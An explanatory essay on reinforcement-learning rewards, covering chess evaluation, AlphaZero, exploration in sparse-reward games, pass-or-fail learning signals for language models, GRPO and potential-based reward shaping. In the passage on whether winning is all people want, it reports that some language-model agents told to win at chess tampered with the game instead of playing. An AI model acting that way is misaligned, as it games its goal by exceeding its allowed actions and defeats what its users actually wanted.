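Automatic tools helped the team in two ways. One tool identified features whose exact weights seemed to make little difference, and the team then substantially revised several of those features, including king safety. The other showed that the hand-tuned weights for pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low. The team raised them before the match, and some evidence suggests the program played better as a result. Evidently, even specialists who had worked on chess programs for years could choose the right feature and give it the wrong weight.

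Programmers kept building chess programs this way for another two decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation in Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship. This evaluation was also a weighted sum of terms for material, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and much else. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly automatically.

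### Why captures should not earn reward

A designer who wants feedback before the end of the game might reward the agent for captures, using Shannon's piece values. Suppose the reward is 9 for taking a queen, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent that takes the queen and then gets checkmated has a return of 8, while one that wins without capturing anything has a return of 1.

Making the result count for more solves only part of the problem. If a win is worth 200 and a loss −200, the agent still gets more reward on average by giving up two percentage points of its chance of winning to take a queen, because it loses 0.02 × 400 = 8 and gains 9 for the queen. It also has a reason to delay checkmate while there are pieces left to capture. Intermediate rewards are guaranteed to leave the best play unchanged only if they meet a particular mathematical condition, and a plain bonus for captures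 does not meet it.

Shannon's piece values do less harm in an evaluation function than as rewards. In an evaluation function, they estimate which side is likely to win, and the estimate no longer matters once the program finds a forced checkmate. If a designer uses the same numbers as rewards, capturing pieces becomes part of the goal.

### How a final result becomes a judgement of positions

Shannon thought a program's chief weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes. He suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the formula's terms and weights based on the results of games, but he thought the methods known at the time were not very practical.

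Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop, is a practical way to learn from results. Sutton used chess to explain it to Patel in 2025. The agent has a value function that predicts the final outcome. If the agent takes an opponent's piece and the prediction goes up, the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. The agent gets feedback long before the game ends, although the only reward is for winning.

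The update after each step is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimated value of the old position, V(s′) is the estimate for the new one, R is the reward received in between, γ is the discount, and α is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which things turned out better or worse than expected.

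For example, suppose an agent rates its position at 0.20, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It captures a knight, the opponent replies, and the agent rates the new position at 0.50. The capture itself earns no reward. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the new estimate for the earlier position is

0.20 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.50 − 0.20) = 0.23

The error is +0.30, so a learning algorithm that uses it to train the policy will make this capture more likely in similar positions. If the knight was bait and the position after the reply is worth −0.40, the error is −0.60. The estimate falls to 0.14 and the capture becomes less likely, even though the agent took the same piece.

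These later estimates ultimately come from finished games. If the agent rates a position at 0.60 and then delivers checkmate, it receives a reward of 1 and no further value follows, so the estimate rises to 0.64. The next time a game passes through that position, the agent adjusts its estimate for the preceding position towards 0.64 rather than 0.60. Over many games, the results spread back to earlier positions in this way. If the value function is a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for similar positions, including ones the agent has never seen.

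The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever used chess to make a similar point in another 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. A player who loses a piece knows at once, without finishing the game, that something went wrong. Sutskever added that a value function can give such a signal only sometimes. Losing a piece usually means a player has made a mistake, but in the example above White could win only by losing two pawns. A good value function has to tell these cases apart, which it can't do by giving each piece a fixed number of points.

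### AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without an evaluation function written by people. It was given only the rules and started with random play. Its only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses both to look ahead along promising lines, then chooses a move. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so the network keeps learning from slightly stronger play.

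Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning, but the published method trains the value estimate on the final result of the game. If White wins, the target for White is 1 in every position of that game, including any in which White was losing. The result of one game is therefore weak evidence about any one position, but the estimates become useful because the network averages over many games. Sutton's example of an earlier success with temporal-difference learning is TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program.

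AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours and ran for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. Throughout the training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the total at about 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook the 2016 champion version of Stockfish after four hours.

In a match of 1,000 games against that version of Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so an exactly fair comparison is difficult, but AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which directed the search towards the most promising moves.

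In several games AlphaZero gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed by how patiently it did this. Such sacrifices are hard to judge with a formula like Shannon's, because the material is lost at once and the compensation may come later than any search can look ahead. AlphaZero didn't use fixed values for pieces and had instead learned how games from similar positions tended to end.

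### Stockfish after the hand-written formula

Stockfish later adopted a learned evaluation too, but kept its own very fast search. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network alongside the formula that experts had written. They had trained the network on millions of positions evaluated by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to predict roughly what that search would find without running it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. The gain was about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means scoring about 63% against the weaker side.

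The gap widened as the networks improved. According to the project's wiki, quoted in the forum post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker, and the developers removed it in August 2023. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024.

By 2026, Stockfish 18 was stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and it could search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest machines. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more Elo points. Its developers trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero.

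People still influence how Stockfish judges a position by choosing what information the network receives and how to train it, though they no longer decide what an isolated pawn is worth. For version 19, they removed some redundant inputs about threats and added new ones about pairs of pawns.

### What chess has that other tasks lack

AlphaZero's method also worked for other games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. When Patel asked whether this lack of transfer was a limit of reinforcement learning, Sutton replied that the researchers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. Each game also came with exact rules, which most tasks lack.

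The rules gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator as well as a reward, because a move has exactly the same effect in training as in a match. The simulator was also fast. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, or about 1,400 per second. A robot that took ten minutes to clean a kitchen would need more than 800 years for as many attempts. Simulated kitchens would speed this up, but simulated grease would not behave quite like real grease. Sutton similarly distinguishes mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, from the physical world, where it has to learn them.

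Self-play gave the agent an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the reward is always −1 and doesn't show which moves were better. Two equal beginners each win some games, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the agent. Cleaning a kitchen doesn't get harder as a robot gets better at it, so someone has to find or design suitable tasks.

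A value function learns little without many finished attempts. Patel asked Sutton about a startup founder who may wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton answered that the same process applies, because signs of progress raise the founder's expectation of success, and that rise rewards the steps that led to it. But the founder has to know what counts as progress. A chess program can learn this from millions of completed games, but no one can found that many companies.

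Language models can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and check each answer, but it is harder to tell halfway through whether an attempt is going well. In the Sutskever interview, Patel mentioned that the developers of DeepSeek's R1 model were concerned that it may be hard to learn the value of partly finished reasoning. He pointed out that a model can have a wrong idea and later correct it. Sutskever still expected value functions to be useful there, though he thought the same results could be achieved more slowly without them.

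### Is winning all that people want?

Even within the rules, someone must choose how much a draw is worth. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an agent is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. A player who must win the last round to take the title would prefer the gamble. If a draw is worth −0.5 instead, the agent should gamble whenever its chance of winning is above 25%. Deep Blue had a setting for this, called contempt, which adjusted the value of a draw to suit the opponent and the state of the match.

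Many people who play against a computer don't want the strongest possible opponent. Shannon noted that a programmer could weaken his machine by having it look less far ahead, or change its style by altering the weights. But a weakened program doesn't necessarily make the mistakes a person would. The chess program Maia was instead trained on online games between people to predict the move that a human player of a given strength would choose, including mistakes that a reward for winning would train away.

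A program that teaches chess needs yet another kind of reward. The best move for a lesson may be one that sets a problem the pupil can just about solve, even if a stronger move would end the game. To reward the program for teaching well, someone would have to decide how to measure the pupil's progress, and perhaps their continued enjoyment of chess, since the result of the game is little evidence of either.

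People also expect a win to be fair. The one-line reward leaves this out, which was harmless for AlphaZero because it could only make legal moves. An agent with access to the computer that runs the game can also tamper with the game. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some language-model agents told to win at chess did this instead of outplaying their opponent.

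## Why learning from a rare reward is slow

Self-play gave AlphaZero some wins to learn from early on. In many tasks a beginner never succeeds at all.

Suppose an agent has to pass ten junctions in a row, each with four doors. At each junction one door leads on, and the other three end the attempt. The agent earns a reward of 1 for passing the tenth junction and 0 for everything else. If it picks doors at random, its chance of success is 1 in 4¹⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to earn its first reward.

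If the agent also gets a signal after each correct choice, it can keep the doors it has found and guess only at the next one. Finding the right door among four by random guessing takes four tries on average, so ten junctions take about forty. An eleventh junction would raise the total to only forty-four, because the tries at each junction add up. Without the signal they multiply, so an eleventh junction would raise the total from about a million to more than four million.

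Until the first success, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one door to another. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a similar chain, where one of four actions moves the agent a step forward and the other three move it a step back. Many learning algorithms use sampled attempts to estimate how to adjust the policy. In a long chain, random attempts almost never reach the end, so the estimate is almost always zero.

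### What cleverer exploration can do

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that, in a chain with two actions at each step, any algorithm that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen needs on the order of 2ᴴ attempts, where H is the number of steps. Such algorithms include ε-greedy, a common method in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one.

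But an agent can see more than its reward. If it can tell the ten junctions apart, it can remember which doors it has tried and choose new ones. There are three wrong doors at each junction, so it fails at most 30 times and succeeds by the 31st attempt. The reward is as rare as before, so random trying was slow because it ignored everything that happened along the way. If the agent can see nothing but the reward, as when a computer reports only that a password is wrong, no method can do better than trying the combinations one by one. For a password with 4¹⁰ possibilities, that takes about half a million attempts on average.

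The textbook version of this idea is called optimism. The agent adds a bonus to its estimate for each action, and the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that action in that state. An action it has tried 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus of one it has tried once. For algorithms of this kind, the experience they need to learn is guaranteed to grow only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the number of states, actions and steps.

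*PC-PG* (2020) tested algorithms on an artificial lock with ten actions per step and small rewards that favoured dead ends. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved the lock only when it was two steps long. An algorithm that deliberately sought out new states solved it at every length tested.

An agent can explore before anyone has chosen its reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with two phases. In the first, the agent treats each state as a temporary goal and learns a policy for reaching it. It then uses these policies to gather data from every state it can reach with reasonable probability. In the second phase, a planner takes any reward function and computes a nearly optimal policy from the data, without further exploration.

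This suits designers who expect to revise their reward, which Jin and colleagues say is common in practice. The number of attempts it takes is roughly

S² × A × (a power of H) / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. They also prove that no method can avoid the S². With a reward known in advance, S appears only once, so in an environment with 1,000 states the freedom to choose later can cost 1,000 times as many attempts. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a designer with a fixed list of N candidate rewards can do better. The cost is then proportional to S and to the logarithm of N.

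None of these guarantees helps much when there are too many states to visit. An agent cannot visit every chess position, and one that plays a video game from the screen may never see exactly the same picture twice.

### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game, became the standard test of exploration in large environments. On the first level, the player moves an explorer through 24 rooms of traps. To earn the first points, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, and climb another ladder to reach a key, which takes about 70 decisions. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN, the deep-learning system that made Atari games a popular benchmark, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

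The junction calculation would greatly exaggerate the difficulty here. With 18 joystick actions and 70 decisions there are about 10⁸⁸ sequences, but a great many of them reach the key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. It adds that later algorithms reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, so DQN's score of zero was probably not due to exploration alone. Scoring much higher than 2,500 did require something new.

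Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, adapted the counting bonus to screens that rarely repeat. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen was, then measured how much that estimate rose after one more sighting. If a screen's probability goes from 1 in 100 to 2 in 101, the model is behaving as if it had seen the screen once before. This "pseudo-count" N gave a bonus of

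0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 after one sighting and 0.005 after a hundred. Their agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

### Curiosity bonuses and the noise trap

Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, needs no counts. It uses two neural networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first network's output on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus for a screen x is the squared error

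‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. The numbers mean nothing in themselves. But a network predicts best on inputs like those in its training data, so the error is small for familiar screens and large for new ones. The agent's reward is the game's reward plus this bonus.

With the bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even agents that received only the bonus, and no reward from the game, found more than half of the rooms.

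An older kind of curiosity bonus rewards the agent for errors in predicting what it will see next. This works badly near a source of random noise. Suppose the agent can toss a coin and has to predict the result as a number, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Elsewhere its predictions improve and the bonus fades, so eventually it gets the largest bonus by tossing the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stays in front of a television showing static.

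Burda and colleagues observed the problem in a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with the older kind of bonus averaged 400 points. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it could not predict which room it would be in next.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested the effect in a small world of rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent that earned a bonus for prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available. A second agent, whose bonus accounted for how much of the error was due to noise, was almost unaffected.

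Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. The agent then earns nothing from the coin, because its error stays at 0.25. Researchers had long thought this required too much computation to use at scale, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a version that made progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

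Random network distillation avoids the coin problem because the current screen fully determines its target. Noise can still keep the bonus high for a long time, because every new pattern of static is a screen the agent has not seen before.

A curiosity bonus can also distort behaviour when there is no noise. After collecting all the points they knew how to get, Burda and colleagues' agents often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that the agents had seen few such moments because they are hard to survive. The bonus is a proxy reward, and here it rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted.

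It also failed to encourage long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the points for opening easier doors. The bonus for saving the keys was too small, and agents rarely managed it.

### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that agents with curiosity bonuses forget how to get back to promising places, and that random actions throw them off course on the way. An agent that acts at random on 10% of its steps has less than a 0.1% chance of taking 70 steps in a row without a random action.

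Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a situation from the archive.
2. Return to it, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and record better routes to old ones.

In the ten-junction example, this would make the attempts needed at each junction add up instead of multiply. An agent that can restart at the seventh junction has to guess only one door correctly to make progress.

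The result is a route made of fixed moves rather than a policy, so it fails as soon as something random happens. The second stage therefore trains an agent to play from a point near the end of the route. Once the agent succeeds there, training moves the starting point further back until it reaches the beginning.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points. It also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward there in a billion frames, while agents trained with Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

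Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, improved on this by using copies that explore the game in parallel by acting at random. When one copy dies, it restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score. If several tie, the method picks the one whose screen is least familiar, as measured by random network distillation. The final policies averaged 196,312 points.

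| Method | Average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Restores saved game states in training? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | No |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | No |
| Bonus for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 | No |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | No |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Yes |
| Go-Explore with features chosen by people | 1,731,645 | Yes |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | Yes |
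| Average human player | 4,753 | |

The highest scores all come from methods that can restore the game to an exact earlier state. Simulators allow this, but nobody can restore a real kitchen to exactly how it was before a robot made a mistake.

Progress without this ability has been slower. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent that learns skills lasting many steps, such as going right and down a ladder. It learns them by moving towards parts of the game that its usual behaviour rarely connects, without using the game's reward. With these skills, the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is a handful of decisions away instead of 70. In another game, *Private Eye*, a single skill led to an important object that would otherwise take about 600 correct decisions. Even so, their agent and the others they compared it with struggled on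 a set of ten hard games, and none achieved a positive score in *Pitfall!*

### What people still decide

Exploration methods reduce the need for informative rewards, but people still build a good deal of knowledge into the methods. For example, the basic version of Go-Explore compares shrunken pictures of the screen to decide whether two situations count as the same. When Ecoffet and colleagues instead had it compare the room, the explorer's position, the level and the keys held, the average score rose about fortyfold to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

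Burda and colleagues let the curiosity bonus carry over from one game to the next, because otherwise an agent might avoid a risky jump towards a new room. They did not carry over points, because then an agent could have collected an easy reward, died on purpose and started again. They also found that the agent played much better if it discounted points less steeply than the curiosity bonus.

Mhammedi and Cohan describe their results as free of domain-specific knowledge, but they made several choices for particular games and tasks. They counted losing a life as a failure. In *Pitfall!*, they also counted losing points as a failure and switched off the timer during exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they added a rule to stop the search from exploiting a bug. For tasks with a simulated hand, they gave an extra reward of 1 for first touching the door handle, hammer or ball. These changes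 are small compared with writing a full dense reward, and the final policies learned only from the original rewards, but someone still had to notice that each change was necessary.

### How much can one pass or fail teach?

A pretrained language model starts out far more capable than an agent that picks doors at random, but it faces a version of the same problem when its reward is a single pass or fail at the end of a long answer.

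Information theory puts an upper limit on what it can learn from that result. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event nearly 10. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an agent passes a task with probability p, the average information from one pass-or-fail result is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. At p = 0.001 it is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. A pass would be very informative but almost never happens, and a fail adds little because it was already expected.

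| Chance of passing | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 4¹⁰ | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 |

The last row describes the ten junctions. A list of the correct doors contains 20 bits, 2 for each choice among four doors. At 0.00002 bits per attempt, collecting all 20 bits takes about a million attempts.

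Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimated that for most of pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits of new information from each token. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that each attempt would take a million tokens, so the model would get less than a millionth of a bit per token.

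Patel, in an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, pointed out that long answers are only half the problem. He writes the efficiency of learning as

bits per unit of computation = samples per unit of computation × bits per sample

Long answers reduce the first factor, and a low chance of success reduces the second. Suppose a model has to complete "The sky is" and starts with no idea which of 100,000 tokens is right. In pretraining it sees the word "blue", which carries 16.6 bits of information. In reinforcement learning it guesses a word and usually learns only that the guess was wrong, which carries almost no information. Even counting the rare lucky guess, the average is about 0.0002 bits per guess.

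Patel adds that raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 should take about as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a model that began with no knowledge would spend most of its training in the range where H(p) is tiny. The learning signal would also be erratic, absent for long stretches and then jumping when an answer happened to be right. This helps explain why developers pretrain a model first, so that it already passes some of the tests when reinforcement learning starts.

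### When every attempt fails

In one widely used method, the problem takes an especially simple form. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Better-than-average answers become more likely, and worse ones less likely. In the usual version, the weight on an answer is

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

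Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer in eight is correct, so the average reward is 0.125. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the weight on a correct answer as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers. Here that is √7, or about 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong answer, so a lone success has a strong effect.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is its difference from the average. The model learns nothing from the question, however much computation went into the answers. The same happens if all eight are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the overall size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is greatest when half the answers are correct.

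For a question the model gets right with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is useless is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With p at 0.001 and eight answers, that is more than 99%. Even 64 answers would all fail about 94% of the time.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems. In one training run with groups of four, 69% of the groups gave no learning signal, and in most of those every answer was wrong. That figure is much higher than the model's average success rate would suggest, because most questions were either far too hard for the model or easy.

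They then compared GRPO with a simpler rule that gives every correct answer a weight of +1 and every wrong answer a weight of −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. The model scored 25.5% before training.

| Answers per question | Comparison with the group average | Fixed +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

Under the fixed rule, a group of wrong answers still makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including the right answer. Doubling the group size removed most of GRPO's disadvantage, as expected if useless groups were the cause.

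A fixed rule is unlikely to help a model with a question it cannot already solve, for the same reason that ruling out one word at a time is a poor way to arrive at "blue". In the same experiments, training with the rule raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. Training had mainly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

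### Learning from more than the result

Ord and Patel are measuring the information in the reward, but an agent can also learn from other things. The agent at the ten junctions needed only 31 attempts because it remembered where each door led. An agent that learns a model of its world gets a new observation to predict at every step, whether or not a reward follows. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company fails has likewise learned far more than the fact that it failed.

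A value function also helps by using the results of past attempts to evaluate new ones before they finish. It cannot contain more information about success than those results do.

Search can give an agent much more information to learn from than the reward does. The result of a chess game carries at most 1.6 bits, because it can only be a win, a loss or a draw. AlphaZero also learned from the moves its search preferred, and a choice of one move from 30 can carry up to 4.9 bits. Over the 80 positions of a 40-move game, the maximum is nearly 400 bits. The extra information comes from calculating with the rules of chess, so this method works only where such calculation is possible. Self-play also kept AlphaZero's games close to even, which is when a result is most informative. In a test run, OpenAI's agents for the video game *Dota 2* made progress even when they were rewarded only for winning.

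Bits also differ in value. Ord points out that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but that it is nearly always worth knowing whether an answer was correct. Patel agrees and adds that text on the internet rarely shows how to notice and correct one's own mistakes, which a model can learn by trying. But he notes that a model can get these valuable bits only once it succeeds reasonably often.

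Ord therefore presents his figures as limits on learning, not measurements of it. He guesses that reinforcement learning will make models very good at the tasks developers train them on, but will improve other tasks less than pretraining did. In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he looked for the inefficiency in OpenAI's published charts and concluded that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few points read from charts with missing labels, and that better algorithms can more than double the gain from the same increase in training. The second objection matters more, because an algorithm can make better use of a pass or fail result even though the number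 of bits in it is fixed.

### Exploration in language-model training

*POPE* (2026) tested two ways to help a model with 4 billion parameters learn from problems it could hardly ever solve. Encouraging more variety in the choice of individual tokens, so that the model would try more varied answers, did not make more of the problems solvable. Mixing in easier problems did not help much either, because what the model learned from them did not carry over to the hard ones.

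*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) similarly found that training a model with GRPO directly on problems it had failed 64 times in a row brought little or no improvement. Several other methods save computation but leave the hardest problems unsolved. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward, and another that predicts which questions will be uninformative and skips them. The model then spends its time on questions it sometimes gets right.

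However, repeated failure doesn't prove that a model has no chance of success. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looked at eight problems that neither a pretrained model nor its reinforcement-trained version had solved in 16 attempts each. When the researchers made the pretrained model begin its answers with "Alright, I", 3 of its 128 answers were right. They warn that this is a tiny effect on problems they selected after the fact. But a method that learns by comparing answers within a group gets some signal from a few successes, and would get none without them.

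Language models can also explore badly while carrying out a task. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave them a limited number of tries at finding the best option in several interactive tasks, and simple hand-written strategies consistently did better. In a search for the highest point on a hidden landscape, the models often settled on a nearby hill and spent their remaining tries around it. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores later that year show that stronger models with good memory can explore unfamiliar games very well, partly because they already know a lot about how games work.

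When a problem is too hard for a model, the more promising remedies make success more likely. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrites the problem in easier forms. *POPE* gives the model the beginning of a known solution and lets it find the rest. Even part of a solution can help a great deal, since an agent that already knew the first seven doors would need only 64 random attempts, on average, to find the other three.

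## Intermediate rewards and when they leave the goal unchanged

In the ten-junction task, a signal after each correct door cuts the number of attempts from about a million to about forty. Reward shaping means adding such signals to a reward that would otherwise arrive too rarely. The designer keeps the reward that defines the task and adds a bonus or penalty at each step, and the agent trains on the sum. It may learn faster, but the best policy for the sum may not be the best policy for the task.

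Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

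### Paying for progress without paying for circles

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end, much like the five-cell corridor. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward between positions, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. It can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

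The designer can fix this by giving each position a number, called its potential, and making the bonus equal to the change in potential. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, a step forward still earns 2. But a step back now loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2 in total, as it did before the bonus was added.

| Route from the first position | Return without a bonus | With 3 for each step forward | With the change in potential |
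|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The last column is always 9 higher than the first column of returns, so the direct route stays the best.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

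F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount as in the return. The best policies with this bonus are exactly the best policies without it.

To prove this, add up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T, discounting each one like any other reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the next one. The same happens at every later state, which leaves only

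γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the end state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the total is also −Φ(s₀) as long as the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards 0. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

The discount factor γ in the formula prevents the agent from gaining extra reward by going in circles. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3, then back again. If the bonus were simply the change in potential, the agent would gain 3 on the way out and lose 3 one step later, which is discounted to 2.7, for a net gain of 0.3. With the correct formula, it gains only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the way out and still loses a discounted 2.7 on the way back, so the round trip adds nothing.

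*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks with episodes of finite length, the only requirement on Φ is that it be 0 at every end state. The goal in the four-position example could have a potential of 9 because there was only one way to finish and no discount, but a chess game can finish in several ways. Suppose a designer uses the material balance as the potential, so that capturing a queen earns 9. If the agent is then checkmated while still a queen ahead, the move into the end state subtracts the 9 and the return is −1. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the agent keeps the 9 and the return is 8, as it would be with a plain bonus for captures.

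Ng and colleagues also proved that any added bonus without this form can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure the bonus is safe. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses without this form.

### Someone still has to choose the potential

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent learns it quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. In the five-cell corridor, a potential that is highest in cell 1 would reward the agent for walking away from the goal. The agent would eventually lose every such bonus, but it would need experience to learn that.

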